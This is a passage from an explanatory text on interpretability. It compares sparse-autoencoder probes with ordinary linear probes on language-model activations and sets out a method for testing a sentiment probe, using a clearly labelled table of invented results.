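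Such a latent would miss "I love this." The sentiment example is invented, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in SAEs with fewer active latents. They also proved that absorption improves the training objective when one feature occurs only with another. *Tree SAE* (2026), a study of a newer design, still uses the first-letter task to measure absorption. Absorption doesn't affect an ordinary probe, because the activation at "love" still contains p.

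A probe that uses several latents could avoid the problem of absorption, because it can include the latents that have absorbed the concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on 113 datasets with Gemma-2-9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They picked the 16 or 128 latents whose activations differed most between the two classes and trained logistic regression on them. They then used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset. Average AUROC was slightly lower when they chose from these probes and five ordinary methods than when they chose from the five ordinary methods alone.

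Much of the apparent advantage of SAE probes came from using more tokens. They beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's highest value over all tokens, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods could also use an attention probe. These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so the differences between them depend on only a few datasets.

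SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French ones, because it wasn't active on the French translation of the phrase at all.

Smith and colleagues found that sparse probes transferred worse than ordinary ones. They had expected the opposite, since a probe with only a few latents is less able to learn shortcuts. With enough latents, SAE probes classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on the new collections, where the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.999. To find out why, the researchers trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, so the SAE had discarded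 information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar texts.

On *AxBench*, SAE latents detected concepts much better when researchers chose them using labelled examples (average AUROC 0.917) than when they relied on the latents' existing descriptions (0.695). The higher score is close to the linear probe's 0.940, but also to the 0.914 of a classifier that only counts words. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise found that SAEs steer much better when researchers use labelled data to choose the latent. An SAE can remove the need to train a direction, but choosing a good latent apparently still requires labelled examples.

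Tillman and Mossing, however, found that SAE probes beat probes on raw activations when they didn't prompt the model first. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest value over all tokens, so an attention probe might have narrowed this gap too.

SAEs have been more useful for finding faults in training data. One of the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca activated on question marks, and Smith and colleagues realised that only the harmless prompts included questions. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that activated mostly on full stops, because the AI texts more often ended with one. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also scored punctuation highest. Reading a sentiment probe's top-scoring tokens is an easy check that doesn't require an SAE.

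### Testing a sentiment probe

The following test separates the possible causes of an error on plain sentences. Several steps come from Choo and colleagues' study of user requests.

1. Write the plain texts before looking at any of the probe's results, in pairs of praise and criticism, and group them by kind. Fifty pairs of each kind are enough for a rough answer: a recall of 90% then has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Fifty sentences from one template tell us less, because they tend to fail together. Choo and colleagues allowed for this by treating each group of related requests as a unit when they calculated their margins.

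2. Have several people label the texts, and record how often they agree.

3. Ask the model about the sentiment of each text, with the question after the text. Treat wrong answers with caution: in Choo and colleagues' study, probes classified over 92% of requests correctly in all four models, but the models did much worse when asked to classify the same requests themselves.

4. Train a word-count classifier on the same texts as the probe. If it does just as well on some kind of sentence, that kind can't show that the probe reads more than vocabulary. Choo and colleagues therefore wrote 220 requests with misleading words, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already gives the answer. Their probes beat the best classifier without access to the models' activations by 20 to 24 points. "I enjoyed *Chernobyl*." does the same job for sentiment.

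5. Count the praise and the criticism that the probe labels correctly at the threshold it will actually use, separately for each kind, and calculate AUROC for each kind as well. Also estimate how common the target is in real use. If a probe catches 95% of praise and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, 95% of its flags are right on a balanced test. If only one text in 100 is praise, 16% are.

6. Apply the probe to a second dataset, such as product reviews, without retraining it or moving its threshold.

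7. Ablate the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers get worse on the plain texts as well as on reviews. Random changes of the same size serve as a control.

If the probe gets some kinds of plain text wrong, it also helps to train new probes on the original reviews plus half of all the plain texts, at the same layer and at a later one, and test them on the other half. The training data needs both negated and ordinary sentences, because a probe trained only on sentences like "It never disappoints" could do well by learning that "disappoints" is a positive word.

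### An invented set of results

All the numbers in this table are invented. The original probe was trained on film reviews and reads an early layer.

| Kind of text | Praise caught | AUROC | Word-count AUROC | New probe, same layer (AUROC) | New probe, later layer (AUROC) | Model right | Readers agree with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out reviews | 96% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 97% | 98% |
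| "I love this." | 62% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| "It never disappoints." | 12% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 97% | 99% |
| "I would buy it again." | 54% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 98% | 97% |
| "It was not terrible." | 48% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 61% | 58% |

The probe's threshold is too high for very short sentences. The probe misses 38% of the praise but ranks nearly all of it above the criticism, so a lower threshold for short texts would fix most of the errors. The word-count classifier also ranks these sentences well, which confirms that they are easy to classify.

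The probe fails on praise such as "It never disappoints." because it uses activations from too early a layer. Its AUROC of 0.15 means it mostly ranks criticism such as "It never satisfies." above the praise. Adding negated sentences to the training data barely helps at that layer, because the model hasn't yet combined "never" with the verb, but it works at the later layer.

The original probe ranks sentences like "I would buy it again" poorly, but a new probe trained at the same layer ranks them well. This suggests that the original probe's direction is wrong. A linear probe could detect the praise at that layer, but training on film reviews didn't give the original probe the right weights. Changing the threshold or the layer wouldn't be enough to fix this.

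The problem with "It was not terrible." is its label. Readers barely agree with the label, the model's answers are split, and no probe does well, so sentences like this shouldn't count as plain cases. If readers had agreed with the label and the model had still been wrong, the problem would probably be the model.

The ablation tests whether the model uses the probe's direction. Suppose that removing the direction lowers the model's accuracy from 97% to 70% on reviews but leaves it at 100% on "I love this." and similar sentences. The model then doesn't need that direction, at that layer, to classify very short praise. The new threshold would still work, because the probe can read sentiment from the direction whether or not the model uses it.

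The final check needs new plain sentences. If researchers have already used a set of sentences to choose a threshold, a layer or a direction, a good score on that set is partly a result of that choice.
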